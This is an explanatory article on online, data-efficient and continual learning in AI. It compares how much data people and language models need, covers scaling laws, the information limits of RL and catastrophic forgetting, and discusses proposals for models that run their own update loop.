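# Online, Data-Efficient Learning in AI, and Proposals for Self-Improvement

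## What it means to learn online and from little data

In machine learning, online learning means updating a system after each new experience, without first collecting a dataset. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. People tend to do well at both, learning throughout life and often from a single example. By contrast, developers train the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude once, on very large amounts of text, and then fix the numbers that determine the models' behaviour. Some researchers want models that keep learning after that point, and some want models that run parts of their own training. "Learning" means several different things in this work, and progress on one is easy to mistake for progress on another.

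### How developers make a language model

A neural network consists of simple units with connections between them. Each connection has a number, its weight, which sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights start out random. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training software then looks up the token that really does come next and computes an error, or loss:

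loss = −log p(next token | preceding text; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights together. The loss is large when the model gave the true token a low probability. The software works out in which direction each weight would have to move to lower the loss, and moves all of them slightly that way:

new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss)

The learning rate η is small, so one gradient step changes the model very little. Practitioners keep it small because the same weights hold everything else the model has learned, and a large change could damage that knowledge. The model builds up ability over an enormous number of steps.

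Fine-tuning continues the procedure on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as well-written answers to questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. Each rollout gets a score, which may come from people's preferences or from an automatic verifier such as a test suite, and the update makes high-scoring rollouts more likely.

After training, a model's weights are frozen. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from a news site about AI, points out that a user who praises an answer in a chat does not change them. For now, this is partly a protection. If every piece of feedback changed the weights, malicious users could teach a model racism, and well-meaning ones could gradually wear away its original training.

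A model that is frozen after training does not adapt as the world changes. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that a larger training set cannot make up for this, because real life keeps changing and always contains cases the training data lacked. They say a deployed model learns essentially nothing, so human experts have to rebuild it with new data when it no longer fits its surroundings.

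### One correction, on Monday and on Tuesday

Suppose a company hires a new bookkeeper and sets up a language model to do the same work. On Monday, both record an invoice under the date printed on it. The supervisor tells both to use the delivery date for this supplier, because the supplier prints its invoices weeks early.

For the rest of Monday, the bookkeeper and the model perform about equally well, and both get the next invoice right. The supervisor's message is now in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. The model's output depends on both its weights θ and its context c, and the message changed c. This is in-context learning. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes it as a change in what the model is conditioned on, while the mapping from context to output stays fixed.

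On Tuesday the bookkeeper still remembers the correction without anyone's help, though she could still forget it. She also knows the reason for the rule, so she may think to ask about another supplier that prints early. According to Transformer, the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns with relatively little overlap, while the neocortex adjusts slowly, more like an artificial network.

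On Tuesday, the model has a new conversation with an empty context and the same weights as last week, so it records the invoice under the printed date again. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as forgetfulness between calls, where the model loses whatever it picked up unless someone puts it back into the next prompt. Several methods can restore the correction, and they differ in where they store it.

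| Learner | Where the correction is on Tuesday | Tuesday's invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The bookkeeper | Her brain | Probably right |
| Frozen model, Monday's conversation reopened | The context window, while it fits | Probably right |
| Frozen model, new conversation | At most a chat log that the model does not receive | Wrong again |
| Frozen model with saved notes | A file or database outside the weights | Right if the software retrieves the note and the model follows it |
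| Model that its developer retrains next month on user transcripts | The developer's stored data | Wrong again, and perhaps still wrong next month |
| Model that updates its weights during use | The weights, or a small set of extra weights | Right if one correction moved them far enough |

The "memory" in current products belongs in the row about saved notes. Transformer describes Claude's memory as a separate database that the model can consult much like an attached file.

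*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining*, a short blog post, gives a reason to doubt that monthly retraining is close to what the bookkeeper does. The post distinguishes a "world model", the general competence that retraining on successful transcripts can improve, from a "world state", the record of what has happened in this particular job, which it says exists only in the context. Training can also store particular facts in the weights, so the distinction is not quite that sharp. Still, a model can become a better bookkeeper in general without retaining anything this supervisor asked for on Monday.

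Every arrangement in the table uses either the context or the weights to let experience influence later behaviour. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) states that these are the only two routes for a fixed architecture. A saved note uses the context, because it has no effect until it is added there. Adding to the context needs no training and works on the next task, but old and new experiences compete for limited space, and the model has to process the extra text every time. Changes to the weights persist without taking up that space, but making them takes a lot of computation, and an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on another.

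### Properties that come apart

Zhao, Tu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Exam*, write both routes as one equation:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

The learner has weights θ and a saved state s, which holds everything it retains outside the weights, such as notes or stored procedures. When new experience e arrives, the update rule U turns the old weights and state into new ones, θ′ and s′. If the model is frozen, θ′ = θ and only s can change.

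The main terms in this field describe different parts of that equation. Sample efficiency concerns how much e the learner needs, and one-shot learning is the extreme case in which one example is enough. Online learning concerns timing, with predictions, feedback and updates alternating as experience comes in. Zhao and colleagues point out that this doesn't specify whether the updates go to θ or to s. Continual learning concerns what builds up and survives over many updates. *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (2023) defines it as acquiring, updating, accumulating and exploiting knowledge throughout a lifetime, without limiting how much data the learner may use for each piece of knowledge. In-context learning doesn't change θ, and it doesn't change s either unless something saves the result. Self-improvement concerns who carries out U.

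A system can have one of these properties without the others. A spam filter that takes one tiny gradient step after every email, for years, learns online and continually, but it may still need thousands of examples of a new scam before it catches one. The frozen bookkeeping model learned from one sentence, but lost the lesson when the conversation ended. A program that learns chess by playing against itself produces its own training data, which is a form of self-improvement, but it may play millions of games to learn. A scientist who fits a simple curve once to twenty measurements learns from little data, but not online.

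The same separation appears in engineering. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a system that updates a model's weights while people use it. Each real situation occurs only once, because nobody can reset the world and let the model try again. The system was online and continual by design, but to make it data-efficient they had to add a store of past rollouts, so that training could take several gradient steps on the same experience. The *CLaaS* system stores what it learns in the weights from the start, while *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) studies how to move a benefit that already works in context into the weights, so that the model no longer needs the original experience in its context.

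Even "continual learning" may be too broad a term. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared prompt-based methods, further training on examples, RL and context compression (condensing long material) on sequences of changing tasks. Compression saved resources but did little to help with learning new tasks. Online RL adapted best when facts changed, but noisy rewards easily disrupted it. The paper concludes that continual learning "is not a single capability".

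### Skill, and the efficiency of acquiring it

A system can be very skilled at a task and still be a poor learner. A chess engine, for example, can beat any grandmaster. But if a tournament changed one rule, so that pawns could also capture straight ahead, the engine would keep playing by the old rules until programmers changed its code. They might also have to retrain the part that evaluates positions. A club player is far less skilled at chess but a much better learner, because they could read the new rule and play a passable game that evening.

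François Chollet, an AI researcher, built a theory on this distinction in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can raise it as much as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. He instead defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it started with, what it has experienced and how far the tasks depart from that experience. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs puzzle benchmarks based on his work, uses this definition.

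Chollet's formalism keeps two things apart that everyday talk runs together: the learning system, and the "skill program" it produces, which then does the task. In outline, and leaving out an average over possible courses of training, the measure is

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [ w × GD / (P + E) ]

The weight w measures how much a task matters. GD, or generalisation difficulty, is the share of a solution that the best account of the training examples leaves unexplained. P, for priors, is the share of the solution already present in the system at the start. E, for experience, is the relevant new information the system receives while learning. All three are defined using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general procedure can compute that length, so the formula serves as a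 definition and a guide to building tests, but it can't be used to calculate a score directly.

Skill that a system reaches through a very large P or E adds little to its score, as with the chess engine. A finished engine with no way to learn produces no new skill programs. Repeated examples do not increase E, so a thousand copies of the same invoice count as one. Chollet's efficiency is therefore closely related to sample efficiency but not identical to it.

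Not everyone accepts that intelligence is skill-acquisition efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it, though it grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that a benchmark built on the idea ends up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Both objections concern the word "intelligence", and neither refutes the narrower claim that a system's skill does not reveal how much experience the system needed to acquire it. That claim leaves open whether a system that learns inefficiently is also limited, which is disputed.

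The distinction also affects how to read test results, even those from papers with "learning" in the title. Zhao and colleagues gave frozen models 120 professional tasks, each a series of five assignments in which later ones build on earlier ones. The best system, Claude Code with the model Opus 5, passed 42.17% of the assignments with one submission each, and 47.67% when it could revise once after feedback on a failure. These figures reflect both skill and learning, because a more capable model would pass more assignments even if it retained nothing. Zhao and colleagues note that isolating the knowledge an agent carries from one task to the next would require a matched run that wipes its saved state before each task.

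Mirtaheri and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 109 tasks in four settings: one code repository, one set of file-handling apps, one simulated laboratory and one database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn from that task, and compared the result with the same model retaining nothing. Mean success was 28.8% without retention, 49.4% with the best way of keeping past attempts in the context, and 51.6% with RL updates to the weights added. The first rise, of about 20 points, is learning that a single score could not show. The learning was not very data-efficient, as the model made sixteen graded attempts in every round on a task. The small gain from weight updates also doesn't settle which method is better. On an adversarial task, Fallah and colleagues found that weight updates carried over to later situations better than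 in-context learning did, with less forgetting.

### Who runs the update loop

Any learner that changes with experience goes through the same five-step cycle, the update loop: gathering data, scoring it, computing a change, deciding when to apply the change, and deciding whether to keep it. The bookkeeper does nearly all of this herself, mostly without noticing, whereas in ordinary model training, parties other than the model do this work.

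| Part of the loop | Ordinary training of a language model | The bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Developers select and filter text, commission examples and build RL tasks; the model produces the RL attempts | She notices what happens at work and asks questions |
| Score | Developers define the loss and the rewards; the next token, human raters or automatic tests supply the verdict | She takes the supervisor's word, or checks it |
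| Compute the change | Software does it automatically, by a method that developers chose | Her brain does it |
| Decide when | Developers schedule the training runs, nearly all of them before release | She learns at once, and goes on adjusting later |
| Decide whether to keep | Developers test saved versions and choose one to release | She keeps the rule while it works and drops it if it fails |

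Dupoux and colleagues compare the developers' side of this process to an assembly line and say that current AI has "outsourced" learning to human experts. They propose, as a roadmap, a controller inside the system that would choose among ways of learning and filter its own data.

A machine that takes over part of the loop may only carry it out, or may also decide how to do so. In the experiment with Qwen3.5-9B, software ran the whole cycle without human help. The model gathered experience by making attempts, the benchmark's existing grader scored them, an RL algorithm computed the update after every round, and a fixed rule picked which attempts stayed in the context. People had written the grader, the algorithm and the rule beforehand, and the model could not change any of them.

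Zhao and colleagues rank systems by this second kind of control, using five tiers. On the lowest tier, predefined rules determine what an agent learns from, when it updates and what it retains. On the second, the agent makes those decisions itself, but within one family of tasks and towards goals that people supply. On the third, it applies its way of learning to unfamiliar fields. On the fourth, it also designs its own research, and on the fifth, it also chooses the problems. They place OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Cowork on the lowest tier, with early signs of the second because these agents partly decide which notes and skills to save.

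They use the term recursive self-improvement only for retained changes that improve how the system makes later improvements. A bookkeeping model that saves the note "use the delivery date for this supplier" has learned something, but it hasn't changed how it learns. If it also rewrote its rule for deciding which corrections deserve a note, and handled the next correction better as a result, that change would count as recursive. Even then, the model might need forty corrections to learn what a human bookkeeper learns from one.

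## How much data people and AI models need

A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million words by adulthood. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) compared this estimate with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens that he says developers use to train leading models. He put the difference at close to a million-fold.

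The human half of the estimate seems roughly right. Eighteen years at sixteen waking hours a day come to about 105,000 hours, or 210 million words at 2,000 words an hour. That may be a little high, since the organisers of BabyLM, a research competition, assume that children meet fewer than 100 million words by age 13. The model half is harder to check because the leading companies don't publish their totals. Among developers that do, Meta reported about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Divided by roughly 200 million words, those figures give ratios of 75,000 and 200,000. A ratio of a million would take 200 trillion tokens, which is within Patel's range but well above either of Meta's figures.

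A bigger problem with the ratio is that sample efficiency can only be compared at the same level of performance, and people and language models perform at different levels on different tasks. A language model can write passably about more subjects than any adult, but most adults are better at finding their way around an unfamiliar kitchen. Pretraining teaches models to predict the next token, and according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on the differences between brains and networks, even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, appears to do this better than people. The million-fold figure therefore compares only the amounts of data used. Turning it into a measure of efficiency would require choosing a task and a level of skill, and deciding what counts as a person's data.

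### Evolution and the senses

One objection is that evolution has already pretrained people over billions of years, so a newborn is nothing like a network with random weights. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. His figure for the genome is too high, because each of its 3 billion letters is one of four and needs only two bits, which makes about 750 megabytes. He thinks evolution more likely supplied the settings of the learning process and the signals that drive it, while the connections form during life.

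The genome is too small to store a library of facts, but it could still reduce the amount of data people need, because a very short specification can save a great deal of data. For example, a convolutional network, a common design for processing images, applies the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. A programmer can specify this in a few lines, and the network then doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Evolution may have produced many such shortcuts. They would count as priors in Chollet's formula, and a developer who wanted the same benefit would have to find them too.

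Words are also a tiny part of what a child takes in. Yann LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old's optic nerves had delivered more than a petabyte, over 50 times the text in a large training set at the time. He assumed that each nerve fibre carries 80 bits a second, but Koch and colleagues (2006) measured guinea-pig retinas and found an average closer to 10. At that rate, and allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, a child receives about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age twelve. If a token carries about 4 bits, that is still about 15 times the information in 40 trillion tokens.

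But most of those bits are redundant. Someone who looks at a screen for an hour receives tens of billions of bits from a scene that hardly changes. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that vision models can reduce an image to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and that fairly small models learn such data easily. Patel estimates that all the senses together supply tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. By that estimate, the objection partly succeeds. If a person receives 100 billion tokens by adulthood, a training set of 40 trillion is only 400 times larger.

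Patel answers that the extra sensory data can't be what makes people intelligent, because people who are blind or deaf lack a large part of it and have the same general intelligence as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes a similar argument, but says that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks while their general reasoning often stays normal. The argument is strong for blindness, since sight supplies most of the raw sensory data, but weaker for deafness. A deaf child with signing parents receives a full first language by sight, so it isn't clear that such a child learns language from less data. These cases also can't show how little sensory experience would be enough for general intelligence, because nobody lacks every sense.

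### What an adult brings to a new task

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that the teenager's data, even including sixteen years of general experience, is at least three to four orders of magnitude less than Waymo and Tesla have needed for their self-driving systems.

Network size explains some of this difference in data. The computer in many Tesla cars has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at most, while the brain has more than 100 trillion synapses. Larger networks generally need less data to reach the same performance, so a network small enough to run in a car needs more driving data. The teenager also knows how objects, roads and other people behave before learning to drive.

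Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much adults depend on this kind of knowledge. They built a simple game with ladders, platforms and hazards, and made versions that lacked familiar cues. One version replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks. Others used background textures to hide which surfaces could support the player, made things that worked alike look different, or turned the whole game on its side. Single changes slowed people down substantially. With the main visual cues masked together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. They explored almost at random, and many said they resorted to memorising moves.

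The researchers also tested an RL agent on a smaller game of the same kind. Removing the recognisable objects made little difference to the agent, because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for. It learned more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike. Much of how quickly people learn a new game therefore depends on what they knew before they started. The experiment doesn't show how a person with no such knowledge would compare with the agent, since even in the hardest version the human players still understood space, movement and that objects persist.

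It is fairer to compare an adult with a pretrained model than with an untrained network, and a pretrained model can often learn a new notation from a single example in its context window. But Patel's complaint also applies to the training after pretraining, which updates the model's weights. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, whereas Patel says AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts to write worked examples and marking schemes for each skill they want to add. In RL, a model may then make hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice.

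These figures show how much data companies buy, but nobody has shown that they need that much. Companies may buy more to make their models reliable, or have little reason to economise. Still, both the person and the model in this comparison have already learned a lot before they start, so the gap is harder to attribute to prior learning than the one in driving.

### Tests that limit the data

Some researchers have tried to compare people and machines directly by giving them the same task and a fixed amount of data. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) did this with handwriting, using the Omniglot collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. In the main test, a participant sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character, in someone else's handwriting, among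 20 from that alphabet. People had an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 13.5% for a standard convolutional network and 8.0% for a network designed for such comparisons. The researchers' own program, which worked out what pen strokes could have produced each image, had an error rate of 3.3%.

That program had already trained on 30 other alphabets, including recordings of how people drew them, and its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, so only the last step was one-shot. Neural networks later did much better too. *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati, 2017) reported an error of 1.5% from pixels alone. But *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake et al., 2019), a review of the field, found that many later experiments had made the problem easier. Some trained on more alphabets, and some took the wrong answers from other alphabets, which made them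 easier to rule out. Under the original conditions, a popular newer design still got 13.7% wrong.

The BabyLM competition sets a similar limit for language. Entrants may train a model on at most 100 million words, about what a child hears by age 13, and the organisers test it on grammar and language understanding. In the first round, in 2023, the winning model averaged 0.74 across the tests, while Llama 2, which Meta had trained on 2 trillion tokens, averaged 0.71. Llama 2 did better on the understanding tasks. The winning model was also trained on the same text hundreds of times, far more repetition than a child gets. Many teams tried presenting simple text before difficult text, but mostly gained little.

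In the third round, in 2025, the organisers capped the number of passes at ten. Some entries still beat the best methods of earlier years, mainly through new architectures and training objectives. The entries that used the most computation did not always score best, so at least part of the progress came from better learning. But the tests are narrow, and a model that does well on them is still far from talking like a 13-year-old.

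For learning by trial, the usual benchmark is Atari 100k. A program gets 100,000 actions in each of 26 video games, about two hours of play, and researchers compare its scores with those of a human tester who practised for a similar time. On their scale, 0 is random play and 1 is the tester. EfficientZero, by Ye and colleagues (2021), was the first program to pass the tester on average, with a mean of about 1.9. Wang and colleagues (2024) raised the mean to 2.43 and the median to 1.29 with EfficientZero V2. Even so, it beat the tester in only 15 of the 26 games, and its scores varied enormously (the figures here are rounded):

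| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program tends to win at games where quick reactions constantly earn points, and to lose at games where points are rare and the player has to work out the goal. Recognising a ladder or a key helped Dubey's players in this second kind of game.

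The limit of 100,000 actions also leaves out most of the training. EfficientZero learns a model of the game and uses it to try out possible continuations before each move. It also trains repeatedly on its stored play. The original version made about 120,000 updates on batches of 256 positions, so it used each position from its two hours of play roughly 300 times.

This is a real saving for an engineer whose robot wears out with use, but it is less convincing as a comparison with people. Human brains also replay memories, but a person rehearsing yesterday's game takes in little else, so the rehearsal has to fit into the same lifetime as the experience. The program rehearses between one moment of the game and the next, which takes extra computation but no game time.

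### What a larger model can save

Since larger networks need less data, perhaps current models are simply too small. A formula from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) makes it possible to work out how much size could help. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, often called the Chinchilla paper, they trained over 400 language models and fitted their loss with

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. A, B, a and b are constants, with a ≈ 0.34 and b ≈ 0.28.

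Training takes computation roughly proportional to N × D. With a fixed budget, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to use about 1% less data. The second term then shrinks by a% of its value, and the third grows by b% of its value. At the best split the two changes cancel out:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The second term therefore equals (b/a) times the third, and the loss above E is

(1 + b/a) × B/D^b

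Now let the model become infinitely large, so that the second term vanishes, and call the amount of data it needs for the same loss D′. Then B/D′^b must equal the expression above, which gives

D/D′ = (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = (1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Even an infinitely large model would need more than a tenth of the data. Patel, who rounds the factor to 10, concludes from this that people must be on a different scaling curve.

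The factor depends on the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the Chinchilla results and obtained a ≈ 0.35 and b ≈ 0.37, which give a factor of about 7. Patel says that different constants would not change the nature of the result. He is right for constants near these, but if a and b were both 0.1, the factor would be 2¹⁰, or about a thousand.

The amount of data a larger model saves also depends on the starting model. Many developers train a smaller model on more data than the formula recommends, because a small model is cheaper to run. If the size term is then twice as large as the data term, an infinitely large model would cut the data needed by a factor of 3^(1/0.28), or about 50.

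The derivation also extrapolates a fit far beyond the models it was based on, which had at most about 16 billion weights and saw each piece of text only once. The result therefore limits how much increasing model size alone can help under that way of training. It does not apply to methods that learn more from each example.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest such method is to train on the same text more than once. Up to about four passes, repetition lowers the loss almost as much as fresh text would, but after that the benefit fades and the model starts to memorise. Kim and colleagues (2025) asked in *Pre-training under infinite compute* how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computation. They used 200 million tokens, close to Patel's figure for a human childhood.

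Larger models and more passes eventually made the results worse. The researchers fixed this with stronger weight decay, a constant pull on the weights towards zero that discourages memorising. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. They then trained several models independently and averaged their predictions, which helped further. Extrapolating to ever larger models and ever more of them, they estimated that the full method could match their baseline with 5.17 times less data. A single model one-eighth the size of the group kept 83% of the gain from averaging. Further training on mathematical text needed 17.5 times less data.

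Multiplying the 5.17 by the 8.5 from the Chinchilla formula would count the benefit of very large models twice, because the 5.17 already includes it.

Other groups have created additional training text. Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, found pairs of related documents in a training set, trained a model to write one from the other, and used it to generate new documents on the same themes. For models with 3 and 6 billion weights, training on these new documents as well gave up to about 60% of the improvement that 20 times more unique text would have brought.

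In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on about 160 million tokens of non-linguistic grid patterns before ordinary pretraining. The patterns followed hidden rules, which the model had to infer to predict what came next. It later learned from text 1.4 to 1.6 times faster and ended with a loss measure up to about 6% lower. A warm-up on ten times as much web text helped less. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to look for rules, a prior that requires no human data.

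Several of these gains came within about a year, but they reduced the data needed by only 1.4 to 17.5 times, in fairly small experiments. AI models use hundreds of times more data than people, even when the human total includes a generous estimate of what people take in through their senses. Most of the methods, like EfficientZero, use more computation in order to need less data.

### Better data or better learning

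Language models have improved a great deal in the meantime, but this doesn't necessarily mean that they have become better learners. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provided unusual evidence on this question. It gave the log-perplexity (the average next-token loss) of the company's pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. This means that the geometric average of the probability the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the recent model.

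Pretraining loss began falling roughly seven times faster in early 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, fitted two straight lines to the loss and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards.

OpenAI's disclosure does not separate the effects of better data from those of better learning. The loss falls if a developer adds text, chooses text that resembles the test, enlarges the model or improves the training method. OpenAI gave no figures for the number of tokens, the mix of data or the computation used for each model. It attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and said automation played a smaller part.

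Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asked for the same chart plotted against training computation, and noted that some gains may come from details such as how much code the training data contains. The test consists of code, so a model trained on more code would score better without learning more from each line.

The measurement may also have changed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a 2026 newsletter post, warns that the chart may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. A model that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens will usually have a higher loss on each one, even if it understands the text equally well. The post also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the post expresses doubt about this.

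In a smaller experiment, Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the causes. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. Better text collections reduced the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. The largest runs used only 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards, and some improvements to recipes may only help larger models. But if the result holds, most of the progress came from the gathering step of the update loop, in which people and their software choose what the model reads, rather than from improvements to the learner.

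### What a model can learn from a pass or a fail

In ordinary pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token, but in reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with a simple pass-or-fail test, it may write thousands of tokens before it gets any. Ord quantifies this difference in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025).

He measured the information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, the verdict on one rollout carries on average

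H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 when p = 0.5. At a pass rate of 10% or 90% it is about 0.47, and at 1% or 99% only about 0.08, because the verdict is rarely a surprise. A task that is far too hard teaches the model almost nothing, and so does one that it has nearly mastered. Ord points out that this is awkward for developers who want to raise a model's reliability above 99%.

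For pretraining, he started from the roughly 16 bits needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of up to 100,000. A model that has already learned a lot can predict most of the next token, so he estimated that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of training. As a check, he divided the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights by the number of its training tokens, using rough estimates of both, and again got about 3 bits per token.

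A rollout on a hard reasoning problem can take more than 10,000 tokens, so it provides less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guessed that tasks that take a person an hour or more would require a million tokens, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. He concluded that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computation.

Ord's numbers are upper limits, and a model may fall well short of them in either kind of training. Developers can raise the limit by giving partial credit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer score. He also notes that some bits are more valuable than others. Knowing whether a solution works is nearly always useful, unlike knowing the exact wording of a hasty forum comment.

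RL has still clearly worked, but Ord's best guess is that the downside is narrower improvement. Under his hypothesis, RL makes a model very good at the tasks its developers chose and improves it less at others, whereas pretraining improved thousands of skills that nobody had targeted.

The calculation concerns computation more than data. The model writes the tokens in a rollout, so they use up no human text. People have to supply the task and a way to check the answer, and each verdict provides at most one bit of information.

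A person can still get much more information from being corrected than that limit allows. Suppose the bookkeeping model from the previous section could date an invoice by any of eight rules, all equally likely to be right. Finding the right one takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so even ideal yes-or-no questions would need three answers. If the model can only try one rule at a time, its first attempt has a one-in-eight chance of passing and yields about 0.54 bits on average. A supervisor who says "use the delivery date for this supplier" identifies the rule in one sentence, provided the learner can use that sentence.

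## Why neural networks learn poorly from a stream of single experiences

To store the supervisor's sentence in a model's weights, training software has to turn it into gradient steps, which work best on large amounts of mixed data in random order.

### Why developers shuffle training data

Training aims to lower the average loss over a whole dataset. Computing the exact gradient of that average would require running the model on every example before each step. Instead, the software averages the gradients of a random batch of, say, 64 examples. This estimate points in the right direction on average. Its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so a batch of 64 has one-eighth the error of a single example. The errors of successive batches also tend to cancel out.

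A stream of experience lacks these advantages. A bookkeeping model might receive forty invoices in a row from one supplier. Their gradients are nearly the same, so averaging them adds little information about other suppliers, and taking a step on each pushes the weights towards whatever suits this one. If nobody stores the invoices, the model also takes only one small step on each.

### How a new lesson damages an old one

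In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that small neural networks lost most of what they had learned when they learned something new. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it still happens in large language models.

A short calculation shows where it comes from. Let g_old be the gradient of the loss on old examples, and g_new the gradient on a new one. A gradient step on the new example moves the weights by −η × g_new. For a small step, the old loss changes by its own gradient times that movement:

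change in old loss ≈ −η × (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. If it is positive, the old and new examples need similar changes, and the step improves both. If it is negative, the step makes the model worse at the old examples.

Take a model with only two weights, which answers w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its weights are (1, 0), so on the input (1, 0) it answers 1, which is correct. Now it has to learn that the answer to (1, 1) is 0. It currently answers 1, so the error is 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient is the error times the input, or (1, 1). One step of size 0.5 gives

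new weights = (1, 0) − 0.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5)

The model now gives the right answer, 0, to the new input, but its answer to the old input has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The formula for the change in loss does not capture this damage, because the old answer was exactly right and so g_old was zero. The damage comes from the next term in the approximation, which depends on the square of the movement and raises the old loss from 0 to ½ × 0.5² = 0.125. In a well-trained network, the gradient is also close to zero for much of what it has learned, so the harm depends mainly on how sharply the old loss curves upwards when particular weights move.

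The two examples are compatible, since the weights (1, −1) give the right answer to both. The model can approach these weights by alternating between the examples, and after ten more rounds its weights are about (0.97, −0.97). The single step on the new example led to different weights because its gradient contained no information about the old one.

Learning the new example changes the old answer because both inputs use w₁. If the new input had been (0, 1), the old answer would have stayed the same. But generalisation also depends on shared weights, so a network that used separate weights for every example would learn nothing about one invoice from another.

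It isn't clear whether larger models forget less. Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more, but *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites several studies in which larger models and more pretraining data made forgetting less severe.

### Losing the ability to learn

After long training, a network can also become worse at learning anything new, even when it doesn't need to remember the old material. This problem is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated it with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. They drew pairs from 1,000 categories to make a long sequence of tasks, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. For each task, a network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then labelled 200 new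 ones. Later tasks were no harder than early ones, so a fall in accuracy would mean that the network had become worse at learning.

Standard networks got up to 88% right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a much simpler linear network, and some did worse. This happened even though training within each task used batches and repetition.

Another experiment avoided forgetting by continuing to train the network on the old data. The network started with five categories of image and received five more at a time, up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same images. After 40 categories the advantage was gone, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower.

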